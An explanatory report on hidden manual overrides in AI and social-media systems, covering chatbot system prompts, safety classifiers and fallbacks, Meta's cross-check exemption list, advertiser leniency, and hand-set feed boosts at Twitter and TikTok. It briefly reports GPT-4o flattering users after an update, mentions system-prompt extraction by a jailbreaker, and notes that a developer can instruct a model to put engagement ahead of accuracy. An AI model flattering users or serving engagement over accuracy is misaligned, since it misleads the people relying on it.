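# Auditing the Hidden Manual Overrides Layered on Top of Trained Models

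## What stands between a trained model and its user

Commercial AI services rarely show users the direct output of a machine learning model. When someone types a question into ChatGPT or scrolls through Facebook, the company's software may look up the account, check the content against policy, add its own instructions or weights, and sometimes replace the result. Engineers can change most of these steps without retraining the model, and outsiders often cannot tell when they have.

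In this report, the trained model is the fixed set of numerical weights that training produces, which turns an input into an output. An override is a rule or setting that people add after training and that changes what some or all users get when the model is served. The deployed system is the trained model together with every override and filter a user's request passes through, and it is all that ordinary users interact with.

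### Overrides and learned behaviour

A chatbot may avoid a subject because training made the subject less likely to come up, or because somebody wrote "do not mention this" in a file. The two look identical to the user. Engineers can delete the override without changing the weights, but to remove a learned habit they have to retrain the model or go back to an older one.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models began to fill their metaphors with goblins and gremlins. Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI traced the habit to an optional personality called "Nerdy", which ran on a system prompt, a set of instructions that the operator places ahead of the user's message and that the user normally never sees. The training reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style had also favoured creature words, and the habit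 spread to answers produced without the Nerdy prompt. The company retired the personality in March 2026 and filtered its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. OpenAI therefore added an instruction for Codex, its coding agent, not to talk about such creatures.

The habit of mentioning goblins is learned behaviour, and the instruction is an override. OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without the instruction. But an override used in training can also shape learned behaviour. The Nerdy personality was itself an override, and training with it had a lasting effect on the weights. GPT-5.5 never shipped with Nerdy but still used the creature words more than GPT-5.4 had.

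Some safeguards are partly learned and partly manual overrides. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the document reporting the model's tests, risks and safeguards at release, says that the company trained Astra with a second, stricter refusal boundary for cybersecurity and switches it on for accounts it assesses as higher risk. Although the model learned the stricter behaviour in training, the switch is an override because OpenAI decides whose requests get that treatment and can change the decision without changing the weights.

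### A chatbot request, layer by layer

Suppose a user asks a chatbot about a virus. The order here is simplified, because companies arrange the parts differently and some checks run while the model is writing.

The software first looks up the account. OpenAI applies tighter limits on subjects such as sexual content and eating disorders when it knows or predicts that a user is under 18. It can move an account flagged by its misuse monitors into a more restrictive configuration, and it gives vetted customers a looser one. Astra completed 2.4% of requests to write a proof-of-concept exploit (code showing that a security flaw is usable) under standard access, and 92% under Daybreak Blue, the configuration for verified defenders. Such a programme works as an exemption list, meaning a list of accounts or customers to whom a rule does not apply, or applies later or more gently. Automated systems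 and, in some cases, human reviewers decide where an account belongs, without retraining the model. The card describes the kinds of measure but gives no thresholds. OpenAI keeps a fuller internal report, with details it thinks would help attackers.

The next layer is the safety classifier, a separate, smaller model that screens requests or answers and triggers a block or a fallback. A fallback sends the flagged request to a different, usually weaker, model. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, flagged requests went to Claude Opus 4.8, and the safeguards were triggered in under 5% of sessions on average, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. By August the fallback model was Opus 5. Routing determines which model receives flagged requests, and changing it is faster than changing what the classifier recognises. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*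 (2026) reports that staff took several weeks to rewrite the classifier's rules with expert advice, produce new training data, and retrain and test the classifier. In the company's tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. This change is public because Anthropic announced it, and users can see a biology fallback when it happens.

If the request gets through, the software puts the system prompt in front of it. The model's maker sets some of the rules in that text, and so does any outside developer who builds a product on the API, the interface through which developers' software calls a model. The API often has fewer or different overrides than the consumer app. *Prompt Governance?* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026) calls the resulting layers a "prompt stack". Whoever controls a layer can edit it like any other document.

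An episode in April 2025 shows how quickly a system prompt can be changed. An update to GPT-4o had made ChatGPT flatter its users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished rolling out the update on a Friday, pushed a corrective system prompt late on Sunday night, and on Monday began returning to the earlier model, which took around 24 hours. The programmer Simon Willison's *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* made the wording of the change public, using versions that a well-known jailbreaker had extracted. Willison attributed the flattery to the old prompt, which told the model to adapt to the user's tone. OpenAI's later account mainly attributed it to training, in particular to a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Comparing the two leaked prompts shows what changed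 in the prompt, but it can't establish whether the prompt or the training caused the flattery.

Then the trained model runs. Only the company's training staff can change it, and they do so slowly. In the year or so after GPT-4o's launch in ChatGPT, OpenAI made five major updates to its personality and helpfulness, each involving new post-training (the stage that shapes a model's manner and judgement after it has learned from raw text). A new model may get a new name, or it may be released with little notice. OpenAI conceded that it had not proactively announced the April update and that its release notes gave too little detail. The software also sends settings with each request, such as how long the model should reason before answering, and an operator can change those defaults at will.

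The output filter is the last layer. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of the Columbia Convening on Openness in Artificial Intelligence and AI Safety, describes such filters as machine learning models that check generated text for policy violations. For Astra, OpenAI uses two tiers. A fast classifier decides whether a conversation touches on biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, and a slower reasoning model then judges the flagged answers and blocks the high-risk ones. In higher-risk uses, additional classifiers read the model's internal activity as it writes and can pause the output while another check runs. A blocklist is a cruder tool, a list of words, names or topics that makes software stop or replace an output regardless of what the model produced. Anyone with access to the list can add an entry without training a model. The user may see an answer break off,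 which is some evidence of a block, but it does not reveal which entry was responsible.

Not every request passes through all of this, so two people using the same trained model at the same time can be using different deployed systems. For instance, OpenAI's monitor for misaligned behaviour does not cover Astra in one of the company's older APIs.

### A social media post, from upload to feed

On a social network, the trained models mostly make predictions, and hand-set rules determine what happens as a result. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes this division in content moderation. One model predicts whether a post is, say, hate speech. A separate enforcement system then determines whether to delete the post, demote it or send it to human reviewers. An exemption list can be applied at this stage, so that identical posts with the same prediction are treated differently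 depending on who wrote them.

A post that survives moderation competes for a place in the feed. In the For You feed of X, formerly Twitter, a trained model estimates the probability that a given user will react to a post in various ways, and the final score is a weighted combination of those estimates. In simplified form,

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

where each p is a predicted probability (of a like, a reply and so on) and each w is the weight on that reaction. Take two posts with invented numbers. The model gives post A a 10% chance of a like and a 2% chance of a reply, and post B a 4% chance of a like and a 5% chance of a reply. With both weights at 1, A wins by 0.12 to 0.09. If an engineer raises the weight on replies to 10, B wins by 0.54 to 0.30. The model's predictions have not moved at all. A reranking rule is any such hand-set weight, multiplier or filter that changes the order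 a trained ranking model would give. Some weighting is unavoidable here, since the model produces many probabilities and a feed needs one order, so it is less obvious than with a chatbot what the product would look like with the rule taken away.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* notes that platforms tend to adjust their weights frequently, and that Twitter had already updated its published file once since releasing the code. A Meta engineer explains in @Scale's *Reliably Changing Configuration @ Scale* that the company's Configerator tool can send a new setting to more than a million servers in seconds. Thousands of employees regularly make such changes, and over 99% of Meta's services get their settings this way, so moderation and ranking very probably do too.

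Such a change leaves a good record inside the company. A talk at PyCon (2016), a conference for Python programmers, described how Facebook engineers merged each change into a version-controlled repository before it went out, usually in well under 30 seconds. Meta also tries many changes on a few machines first and automatically blocks those that make a service's health metrics worse. This catches crashes, but it would miss a weight that buries one kind of post while the servers run smoothly, unless the team in charge had chosen a metric that would show it. People outside the company may see no record of the change unless it is leaked or published.

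### Why companies rely on them, and what goes wrong

The most obvious reason to use overrides is speed. OpenAI could not have retrained GPT-4o on a Sunday night, and could not restart GPT-5.5's training to fix its goblin problem. Overrides also let a company release a model sooner. Anthropic deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, and estimates that waiting for a finer classifier would have delayed general access by weeks or months. Finally, overrides let one model serve several markets. Anthropic offered Claude Mythos 5, which was the same underlying model as Fable 5 with some safeguards lifted, to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Training a separate model for each market would cost far more than keeping a separate list of rules.

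A harmful rule is as quick and easy to add as a useful one. *AISPA* (2026), a proposal for auditing system prompts, points out that a developer can configure a well-aligned model to act against its users, for example by telling it to put engagement ahead of accuracy. The developer doesn't have to change the weights, so safety tests of the trained model would still find no problem.

Carelessness is probably the more common problem. On April 16, 2026, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming tool, asking for final responses of no more than 100 words unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says that several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. After users complained, staff ran broader tests, removing lines of the prompt to see what each did, and one evaluation showed a 3% drop. Anthropic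 removed the line on April 20. It had written the line while preparing for Opus 4.7, a wordy model, but had also applied it to two older models. The company has since told its engineers to apply model-specific changes only to the model they are meant for.

Two other changes had made the cause harder to identify. In March Anthropic had lowered the default reasoning effort. It had also shipped a change meant to make idle sessions quicker and cheaper to resume, but a bug in that change made Claude forget its own earlier reasoning. Each change reached different users on a different schedule, and together they looked like a general decline. Anthropic needed weeks to separate the effects of changes it had made itself, so outsiders had little chance of doing so. Old instructions pose a related risk. An instruction written for one model's quirk stays in place for later models that lack the quirk,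 unless somebody remembers why it was added and removes it.

### Three kinds of hiddenness

People who complain of "hidden" rules may mean any of three things, and each calls for a different remedy.

The text of a rule can be secret even when its existence is widely known. Neumann and colleagues report that most model providers keep their system prompts confidential, partly to protect proprietary information and make attacks harder. In April 2025, ChatGPT users could know that it had a system prompt but still needed a leak to read it.

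A company can also keep a rule's existence secret. This is worse for anyone trying to check on the company, because users cannot object to a rule they don't know about and testers cannot account for it.

A rule may also be public while its effect on a particular answer stays hidden. OpenAI posted the Codex instructions on the code-sharing site GitHub, where Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* found the ban on goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. But a user who gets an answer without goblins can't tell whether the ban affected it. Fable 5's biology fallback is nearly the reverse, because the user can see that the switch has happened but not exactly which rule triggered it. People need the published text to criticize a rule and a notice on the answer to know whether the rule affected it.

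### Logging, disclosure and audit

Companies therefore have three duties, and they can meet any one while neglecting the others. They should log each override and its changes, disclose the overrides to users or the public, and let an independent party audit them. Facebook's repository is a log that the public cannot read. The Codex instructions on GitHub are disclosed, but posting them did not make anyone audit them. *AISPA* proposes audit without disclosure. Developers would submit their system prompts before launch to outside reviewers, who would look for manipulation, conflicts of interest, missing safeguards and unfairness while keeping the text confidential. Anthropic's new tooling for reviewing prompt changes is useful, but the company is using it to check itself. Logging comes first in practice, since an auditor without a log can examine only the rules in force at the time of the audit.

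The cases ahead, which range from Meta's extra review for prominent accounts to the invisible safeguards of Claude Fable 5, raise the question of who should know about an override: the engineers on duty, an auditor, a regulator, the customer it affects, or everybody. Few studies have asked people their opinion on this. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) asked 109 users whether they wanted transparency about system prompts and influence over them and, if so, when and how. Publishing a rule in full has a drawback when the rule guards against weapons or hacking, because attackers can read it too.

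Test results also depend on which overrides were active. OpenAI reports that Astra, tested without its production safeguards, resisted 91.5% of a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. That figure therefore measures only one layer of protection. OpenAI tested behaviour towards under-18s with the protections for that group in place. Both choices are defensible, but the results describe different systems, and readers can tell only because OpenAI disclosed which safeguards were on.

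## Meta's cross-check program: extra review for prominent accounts

Cross-check is a program at Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, that gives some posts extra human review before the company enforces its rules against them. At first, it covered only accounts on Meta's lists of politicians, celebrities, news organizations, advertisers and others. When a first check found that one of their posts broke the rules, Meta left the post up while staff reviewed it again. In 2021, Meta also began using software to pick posts for extra review, regardless of who wrote them. Outsiders know an unusual amount about cross-check because a former employee leaked documents and an advisory body then questioned Meta for over a year.

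### How the program came to light

In early 2021 the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions and advise it on policy, was considering the suspension of Donald Trump's accounts. According to the Board's *Policy advisory opinion on Meta's cross-check program*, published in December 2022, Meta did not mention cross-check in the material it first sent. It described the program only when the Board asked whether Trump's account had received different treatment. The Board then recommended that Meta explain the program to the public and report how cross-check's error rates compared with those of ordinary enforcement.

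That September, The Wall Street Journal published internal documents from former employee Frances Haugen. Staff who had examined the "whitelisting" of accounts called it "not publicly defensible". The Journal reported that the program covered at least 5.8 million users in 2020, and that listed users had 24 hours to edit or delete a violating post to avoid any penalty. Haugen said Meta had repeatedly lied to the Board. The Board concluded, more mildly, that Facebook's team had not been "fully forthcoming" and that some of its answers were incomplete.

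On September 21 the Oversight Board publicly called for transparency about the program. A week later Meta said it would ask the Board for advice. Nick Clegg, then the company's vice president of global affairs, described the request as proactive (*Requesting Oversight Board Guidance on Our Cross-Check System*, 2021).

### One post, two accounts

Suppose an ordinary user and a celebrity on the cross-check list post the same abusive message, and a classifier flags both copies. Meta's enforcement system treats the two copies differently only after the classifier has flagged them.

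When an ordinary user's post is found to break the rules, Meta deletes it or covers it with a warning screen. The violation can also count as a strike against the account. Strikes bring increasingly long bans on posting, and users lose their accounts for serious or repeated ones. Only specialized teams, not the moderators who handle such cases in bulk, can apply rules that depend on context or allow newsworthy posts that would otherwise break the rules.

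The celebrity's copy stays up, and people can go on liking and sharing it. In the process that the Oversight Board described in 2022, under the name Early Response Secondary Review, the post could go through five reviews:

1. An automated system or a human reviewer flags the post.
2. A regional team of employees and contractors, who know the language and the local context, looks at it. They can clear the post but cannot remove it.
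3. The Early Response Team, which has more policy expertise and can apply exceptions, looks at it next. This is the first team that can order a removal. It relies on the regional team for translations.
4. In difficult or risky cases, the Early Response Team consults policy specialists and the public policy, communications and legal departments.
5. The team may also pass the case to Meta's senior leadership.

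If any reviewer finds the post acceptable, the process ends and the post stays up, so a violating post has several chances to survive. For illustration, if each extra reviewer has an independent 10% chance of wrongly clearing a violating post, it has a 19% chance of surviving two extra reviews and a 27% chance of surviving three. The same post from an ordinary user would already have been removed. Extra reviews also help posts that don't break the rules, since each one is another chance to catch the original mistake.

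### The ranker, and what happens when reviewers fall behind

The second route, General Secondary Review, reached all users in early 2022. A program called the cross-check ranker scores each flagged post on the sensitivity of its topic, the severity of the likely penalty, the chance that the flag is wrong, the post's predicted reach and the sensitivity of the account. Posts with high scores stay up while they wait for review by the regional teams. The sensitivity of the topic and the account carries the most weight, so prominent users have an advantage here too.

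The regional teams had to review posts from listed accounts first and gave the ranker's queue whatever time was left, so posts in that queue weren't guaranteed a review. If nobody reviewed a post in that queue within two to four days, the software applied the original penalty. Posts from listed accounts had no such time limit, so when reviewers fell behind, those posts stayed up while ordinary accounts' posts came down.

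Many of the posts removed this way probably broke no rules. Staff cleared about 80% of the ranker's selections that they reviewed, according to figures Meta gave in February 2022, and about 70% that spring. The Oversight Board concluded that Meta was very likely removing a significant number of legitimate posts that its own software had flagged as probable mistakes.

Some accounts had stronger protection than cross-check. Before checking whether a post qualified for cross-check, the software looked for a "technical correction", an automatic bar on enforcing one particular policy against one particular account. Meta applied about a thousand of these a day. Its example is reputable publishers who post so often that its spam classifier flags them by mistake. But in the past, different teams had added different corrections to the same account, which together shielded some accounts from many kinds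 of enforcement. Meta called this inadvertent and blamed a decentralized system. Each team may have had a good reason for its own correction, but nobody was checking their combined effect.

### Delays and the Neymar case

Meta told the Oversight Board that posts get most of their views while they are fresh, so speed is crucial to preventing harm. Its target for the regional team's review was 12 to 120 hours, depending on severity, but a final decision on a listed account's post took more than five days on average. Decisions took about 12 days for posts from the United States and about 17 for those from Afghanistan and Syria, and one post took 222 days.

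The company said that it had never meant to run a permanent backlog and that the posts waiting longest were probably low in severity. The case of the Brazilian footballer Neymar casts doubt on that account. Neymar posted a video containing intimate images of another person without that person's consent, a clear violation. It stayed online for more than a day, and an internal review found that people had viewed it 56 million times on Facebook and Instagram. Meta blamed a backlog. The Board replied that any working system of priorities should have moved such a post, from an account with over 100 million followers, to the front of the queue.

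Meta eventually told the Board that it had only removed the content Neymar posted, although it would normally have disabled his account. Meta later announced a deal for Neymar to stream games exclusively on Facebook Gaming. The Board mentioned the deal but did not claim that it explained the leniency. The Board could not establish how often listed users avoided penalties, because Meta said it had no statistically significant data comparing penalties for cross-checked and other accounts.

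### Who got on the list

Meta added accounts to the list by tagging them. The categories included government and civic figures, media and businesses, people involved in major world events, accounts that Meta had wrongly penalized before, and accounts where a mistake could create legal risk. Meta also considered how senior an executive would have to get involved if it made a mistake. It used an "extremely high severity" tag when complaints might reach the chief executive or chief operating officer.

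Businesses could qualify by spending or generating a certain amount of money on Meta's platforms, and a dedicated team made sure eligible government officials were enrolled. But Meta told the Oversight Board that it had no comprehensive system for deciding which journalists and human rights defenders to include, and left the choice to employees who knew each market. A single employee could add an account without anyone else's approval.

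The program favoured rich countries. The United States and Canada had 9% of Facebook's monthly active people but 20% of the listed accounts and 42% of the content reviewed through the list. On average, Meta earned about three times as much per person there as in Europe and 12 times as much as in Asia-Pacific. Together with the spending criterion and the executive-complaint test, these figures support the Board's finding that the program served business concerns more directly than human rights. They don't prove that Meta chose accounts for their revenue, since American accounts may also be more likely to have worldwide audiences.

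### Meta's case for extra review

When the Board began its work, Meta was making about 100 million enforcement attempts a day. The Board worked out what that implies. Even if Meta got 99% of them right,

100,000,000 × 0.01 = 1,000,000

decisions a day would still be wrong. Some of those mistakes remove a journalist's report from a war zone, a photograph taken after breast surgery, or a post that repeats a slur in order to condemn it. Clegg argued that a second look is especially important when many people would see the post. Meta also told the Board that it preferred to leave up too much of this content rather than too little, because of "the perception of censorship".

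The arithmetic is a good argument for extra review, but a much weaker one for allocating that review by account, since most of the million mistakes will affect people who aren't on any list. Through cross-check, only about 0.01% of flagged content, or roughly 10,000 posts a day, reached the reviewers who could apply exceptions and context. Even if all of those posts had been wrongly flagged, the reviewers could have corrected only 1% of the million mistakes.

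Meta's main evidence that the program worked was the overturn rate, the share of cross-checked posts that reviewers cleared. For listed accounts, it ranged from 30% to 90% over the year before the opinion. A 30% rate means reviewers found that 70% of the posts broke the rules, after leaving them up for days. A 90% rate could mean that the list mostly protected legitimate posts, or that reviewers were lenient with celebrities. Meta's research listed "incorrect overturns" as one reason people saw violating content. To tell correct decisions from lenient ones, Meta would have had to check a sample of them, but it gave the Oversight Board no sign that it tracked their accuracy.

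### Why an accuracy figure would miss the exemption

If an auditor compared Meta's classifier with experts on a sample of posts and found it right 99% of the time, the result would be the same whether or not cross-check was running, because the list takes effect after the classifier has judged a post. If the classifier flagged Neymar's video at once, the audit would count that as correct regardless of the video's 56 million views. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) includes accuracy claims for the company's newer moderation models, and such figures also don't measure the effect of overrides like cross-check.

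Overall accuracy would barely reflect failures in cross-check, even if it measured what finally happens to each post instead of what the model predicts. With the Board's figures of 100 million attempts and 99% correct outcomes, if all 10,000 escalated posts broke the rules and reviewers wrongly cleared every one, accuracy would fall only to 98.99%. Delay would not affect accuracy at all, since a post that Meta removes after 12 days still counts as a correct removal.

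Meta's main public measure, prevalence, is the share of all views that are of violating content. It includes views of listed accounts' violating posts while extra review delays their removal, but combines them with views of everyone else's posts. To find the exemption, an auditor would have to separate listed accounts from the rest and compare how long violating posts stayed up, how many views they received and what penalties followed. Nobody outside Meta can make that comparison without knowing which accounts are on the list.

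The Oversight Board repeatedly asked Meta for the list of accounts in the program. Meta refused on privacy grounds, though the Board's legal advice was that Meta could have disclosed more. Almost five months after the first request, Meta supplied a version without names that gave each account's type, country and language, and whether Meta considered it "civic" or a "partner". For a quarter of the Instagram accounts, even those details were blank or negative, so the Board learned only that the accounts existed. Meta fully answered 58 of the Board's 74 questions, partly answered 11 and did not answer five. It also did not disclose how many accounts had technical corrections, or what kind of accounts they were.

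### The recommendations and Meta's answers

The Board accepted that a program to prevent mistakes could be useful and made 32 recommendations for rebuilding this one. It wanted separate reviewers for accounts that matter for human rights or public debate, so that those accounts would not compete with advertisers for attention. Commercial partners could stay on a list unless they kept breaking the rules. In March 2023 Meta said it would implement 11 of the recommendations in full and 15 in part, was still assessing one, and would take no further action on five. The table lists the main recommendations, with the reasons Meta published.

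| What the Board asked for | Answer | Meta's reason or qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Separate lists for business and human rights reasons | In part | Some accounts belong in both groups |
| Clear, public entry criteria | In part | It would describe the categories in more detail but keep the specific criteria private, to prevent manipulation |
| A way for users to apply | Refused | Bad actors would try to exploit it |
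| Removing or hiding severe content during review | In full | It said it already removed some "extremely high severity" content |
| An end to the backlog | In full | It would consider letting the original decision take effect when volumes spike |
| Public marks on listed politicians, business partners, media and other commercially important figures | Refused | Marks would attract attackers and encourage people to game the system |
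| Figures for views of violating posts during review | Refused | It already published prevalence |
| Regular reports on overturn rates, delays and lists | In part | It would not commit to particular metrics |
| A review of every listed account at least once a year | In part | It would review a small group of former officials and other civic figures every three years |
| Access to non-public data for outside researchers | In full | It promised to "evaluate possible solutions" |

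Some of the labels overstate Meta's compliance. The recommendation on researcher access is labeled as fully implemented, though Meta promised only to evaluate solutions. Another recommendation was that at least two employees approve each new entry. Meta marked it as partly accepted, but argued that involving a second person would take staff away from urgent work, and offered yearly list audits and quality checks instead.

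Meta mostly agreed to change how its staff ran the program but mostly refused to let users see whom it protected. There is some security reason for this secrecy, because a hijacked account is more useful to an attacker if its posts stay up for days. The Board replied that Meta could protect listed accounts better against hijacking, that people already assume celebrities are on the list, and that vulnerable people such as human rights defenders should be marked only if they chose to be. Security can't explain why Meta also refused to publish the total number of views during review, since that figure would identify nobody. Meta's only reason was that it already published another figure.

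The Board also wrote that internal audits fall short without external ones. None of its 32 numbered recommendations required an outside audit, however, and researcher access was the closest they came. (The EU's Digital Services Act has since made yearly independent audits compulsory for the largest platforms.)

### The program in 2025 and 2026

Meta renamed the list-based route Secondary Sensitive Entity Review in April 2024. In its report for the second half of that year, Meta wrote that it could not share how many accounts it was adding to cross-check lists. In the same report, it declared a recommendation about nominations from civil society complete, although the Board had said it would judge that recommendation by such numbers.

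According to Meta's *H1 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, the cross-check teams also asked the Board in March 2025 how to extend the program's protection to more users. One result was more investment in Dynamic Multi Review, which assigns several reviewers to a post, with the number depending on factors such as the post's views and potential for harm. This bases some protection on the post rather than the account, as the Board had wanted. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* still described the work on the 2022 opinion as ongoing.

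The size of the list came out in court after New Mexico sued Meta under the state's consumer protection law, partly over public promises that the same rules applied to everyone. Rijo (2026), in *Meta's cross-check list grew 59-fold to 799,000 US accounts by 2025*, reports that the list had 13,500 US entries in November 2020 and more than 799,000 on August 29, 2025. In a deposition that the state played in court in September 2026, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said that the rules were the same for everyone. He had not seen the list and was not sure whether Meta had adopted the Board's recommendations. The jury found 43.9 million violations, and on October 21 the judge set a penalty of $25 billion. The longest passage in the written judgment is about cross-check, but the penalty was not for the list alone, because the case also covered Facebook's privacy statements.

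Part of the 59-fold rise may come from a change in what Meta counted. If the Journal was right about 5.8 million users worldwide in 2020, a US total of 13,500 for the same year is implausibly low, and the two numbers very likely count different things. A longer list could also mean that more journalists and activists now get protection. Still, Meta announced formal criteria and a removal process in December 2022 to keep the list from growing without proper controls, and it has not published the figures needed to check whether those controls worked.

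A long list can still leave out accounts it should include. Shortly before the US midterm elections of 2026, Meta wrongly took action against the Instagram account of No Kings, an American protest movement. The Oversight Board (2026) said that Meta's systems for preventing mistakes should have caught the error, and that it was unclear why the movement's accounts were not in cross-check. Users with no public profile have even less protection. Constantin (2026), in *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, reports that Meta's automated moderation was deleting Facebook and Instagram accounts by mistake, and that the only way to appeal was often through more AI.

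### Leniency toward big advertisers

Meta has also treated advertisers differently according to what they spend. Reuters' *Meta is earning a fortune on a deluge of fraudulent ads* (2025) drew on internal documents from 2021 to 2025. One from 2024 stated that Meta would block a small advertiser only after at least eight flags for promoting financial fraud. Others showed that some bigger spenders, known as "High Value Accounts", could collect more than 500 strikes without losing their accounts.

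Meta applied a separate threshold to advertisers in general. Its software estimated the probability that each one was committing fraud, and the company banned an advertiser only if the estimate reached 95%. Below that, it charged suspected fraudsters more to win ad auctions. An advertiser with an estimate of 90% could therefore keep advertising on Facebook even if the estimate was accurate. In the first half of 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers also had to keep the total cost of its actions to Meta within 0.15% of total revenue, or about $135 million.

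Meta's spokesman Andy Stone told Reuters that the documents gave a selective and distorted view. He said the 0.15% came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit, higher auction prices were meant to make suspicious advertisers less competitive, and user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months. None of this rules out a more lenient strike limit for big spenders, because total reports can fall while the biggest accounts keep their privileges.

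*Meta tolerates rampant ad fraud from China to safeguard billions in revenue* (Horwitz and Tham, 2025), a second Reuters investigation, found an arrangement much like cross-check. Meta sells most of its Chinese advertising through large agencies. According to a summary by ScamWatchHQ, a site that tracks scams, top agencies had "mistake prevention" status, which kept their flagged ads running until a person reviewed them. Meta conceded in an internal document that the extra time was enough for scammers. Fortune (2025) reports that over 75% of harmful ad spending came from accounts with partner protections, and that Meta decided against penalizing high-spending partners because of the "high revenue impact".

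EMARKETER's *Meta's massive China ad fraud problem hurts marketers—and Meta itself* reports that a dedicated anti-fraud team set up in early 2024 cut the share of Meta's China revenue that came from violating ads from about 19% to 9% within six months. Meta then disbanded the team, lifted a freeze on new Chinese partners and shelved planned anti-scam features, and by mid-2025 the share was back to about 16%. Because so many things changed at once, the rebound can't be attributed to the agencies' protected status. But consultants found that Meta's whitelisting made large-scale fraud easier to run and harder to shut down.

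## Hand-set boosts in the feeds of Twitter, X and TikTok

Cross-check affects whether a post stays up, but companies can also decide by hand how many people see a post. The best-known cases come from Twitter, which Elon Musk bought in 2022 and renamed X in 2023, and from TikTok, the video app of the Chinese company ByteDance. The public learned of the boosts at both companies because employees talked to reporters. X has since published much of its ranking code, which shows a good deal about its general rules but much less about whether anyone gets special treatment.

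### How a multiplier reverses the order

A feed's basic score is the weighted sum introduced earlier, in which each predicted probability p counts according to its hand-set weight w. Many feeds then multiply that sum by a further number, m, for instance to favour paying users or to hold back an author's third post in a row. The full formula is

score = m × Σ(w × p)

where Σ stands for the sum over all the reactions. For a post that no such rule affects, m is 1.

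Suppose, with invented numbers, that a like has a weight of 1 and a reply a weight of 10. The model predicts a 10% chance of a like and a 3% chance of a reply for post A, and 5% and 1% for post B.

A: 1 × (1 × 0.10 + 10 × 0.03) = 0.40

B: 1 × (1 × 0.05 + 10 × 0.01) = 0.15

Suppose also that the predictions are perfect, so of every 1,000 people who see post A, 100 like it and 30 reply. Post A ranks first. If the company then sets m to 4 for B's author, B scores 0.60 and moves ahead of A. Anyone who compared the model's predictions with users' real behaviour would still find no errors.

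A multiplier of 2 would have left B in second place, with a score of 0.30. B needs a multiplier of about 2.7 to overtake A. As the Knight First Amendment Institute pointed out about Twitter's code, doubling or quadrupling a post's score does not double or quadruple its reach, because the effect depends on the competing posts. But a large enough multiplier puts a post above any ordinary post. With m at 1,000, B scores 150, while an ordinary post that the viewer was certain to like and reply to would score 11.

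### Musk's thousandfold boost

On February 12, 2023, Musk and President Joe Biden both tweeted about the Super Bowl. Biden's tweet got nearly 29 million impressions and Musk's got a little over 9.1 million. According to Platformer's *Yes, Elon Musk created a special system for showing you all his tweets first*, Musk flew back to the San Francisco Bay Area that night to demand answers, and his deputies told the engineers they would lose their jobs if they did not fix the problem. About 80 people worked on it.

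By Monday afternoon Twitter had deployed code that multiplied the scores of Musk's tweets by 1,000. The code also let them bypass the feed's quality filters and the rules that stop one account from flooding it. Employees called this a "power user multiplier", although Platformer's sources said it applied only to Musk. Some users opened the app to find a dozen or more of his tweets and replies. By one internal estimate, over 90% of his followers now saw his tweets. By the time the article came out, Twitter had lowered the multiplier but not removed it.

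Musk called Platformer's article "bogus" and blamed a "disgruntled employee" (Fortune, 2023). In a tweet reproduced in Engadget's *Elon Musk reportedly had his own tweets prioritized out of jealousy*, he argued that six months of likes and views disproved the story, but admitted to a brief bug. A six-month review is poor evidence against a boost that was only days old. Platformer had interviews and internal documents, and its account explains what users saw that Monday, but the article did not reproduce the code, so readers cannot check the figure of 1,000.

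The engineers had some reason to make a change, because by some internal estimates Musk's tweets had been appearing only about half as often as they should have. Engineers also suspected that his reach had suffered because so many people had blocked or muted him. The week before, Musk had fired an engineer who told him that people were losing interest in him. Fixing a distribution fault would not have required guaranteeing him a place above every other account.

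Platformer later reported that Twitter had for months given extra visibility to 35 accounts, including those of Musk, the basketball player LeBron James and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. According to Fortune (2023), the company had first drawn up the list to see how algorithm changes affected how users interacted with these accounts. It apparently later used the same list to choose which accounts to boost.

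### The author labels in the 2023 code

Twitter published part of its ranking code on March 31, 2023. Readers soon found that it labelled tweets by Musk ("author_is_elon"), Democrats, Republicans and "power users". Capelouto (2023) reported in *Elon Musk’s tweets get their own category in Twitter’s algorithm* that Twitter officials said the labels only tracked how each group's tweets performed. A comment in the code gave the same explanation. Musk said he had not known about the labels and that sorting people into Republicans and Democrats made no sense, according to Fortune (2023). Twitter then removed the labels from the public code.

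The official explanation may well be true, but measurement can also influence ranking. Solomon Messing, writing for CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, found that Twitter fed its metrics on Musk into the platform it used for experiments. At least historically, the company had used that platform to decide which product changes to launch. If engineers dropped every change that lowered Musk's numbers, the feed would gradually favour him even if no code multiplied his scores. The code doesn't show whether they did this, so an auditor would need records of which changes Twitter rejected and why.

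The 2023 code did contain explicit multipliers for another group, Twitter's paying subscribers. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) reports that in March 2023 the code multiplied a subscriber's score by 4 for viewers who followed the account and by 2 for those who did not. In X's 2025 release, it found, these boosts were gone or were in code that no longer ran, but the trained model still received the author's subscription status as an input. The model may use that input to raise scores, lower them or do neither. A boost that anyone could once read in a settings file may therefore have become learned behaviour, which outsiders can't inspect without access to the model.

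### TikTok's heating button

TikTok described its For You page as a personalized feed that an algorithm ranks by predicting users' interests. In Forbes' *TikTok’s Secret ‘Heating’ Button Can Make Anyone Go Viral* (2023), six current and former employees of TikTok and ByteDance said that staff could also pick a video and push it into people's feeds, a practice known internally as "heating". According to The Daily Beast's *TikTok Reportedly Has a Secret Feature to Make Anyone Go Viral*, an employee enters the number of views a video should get, and the system ensures it gets them.

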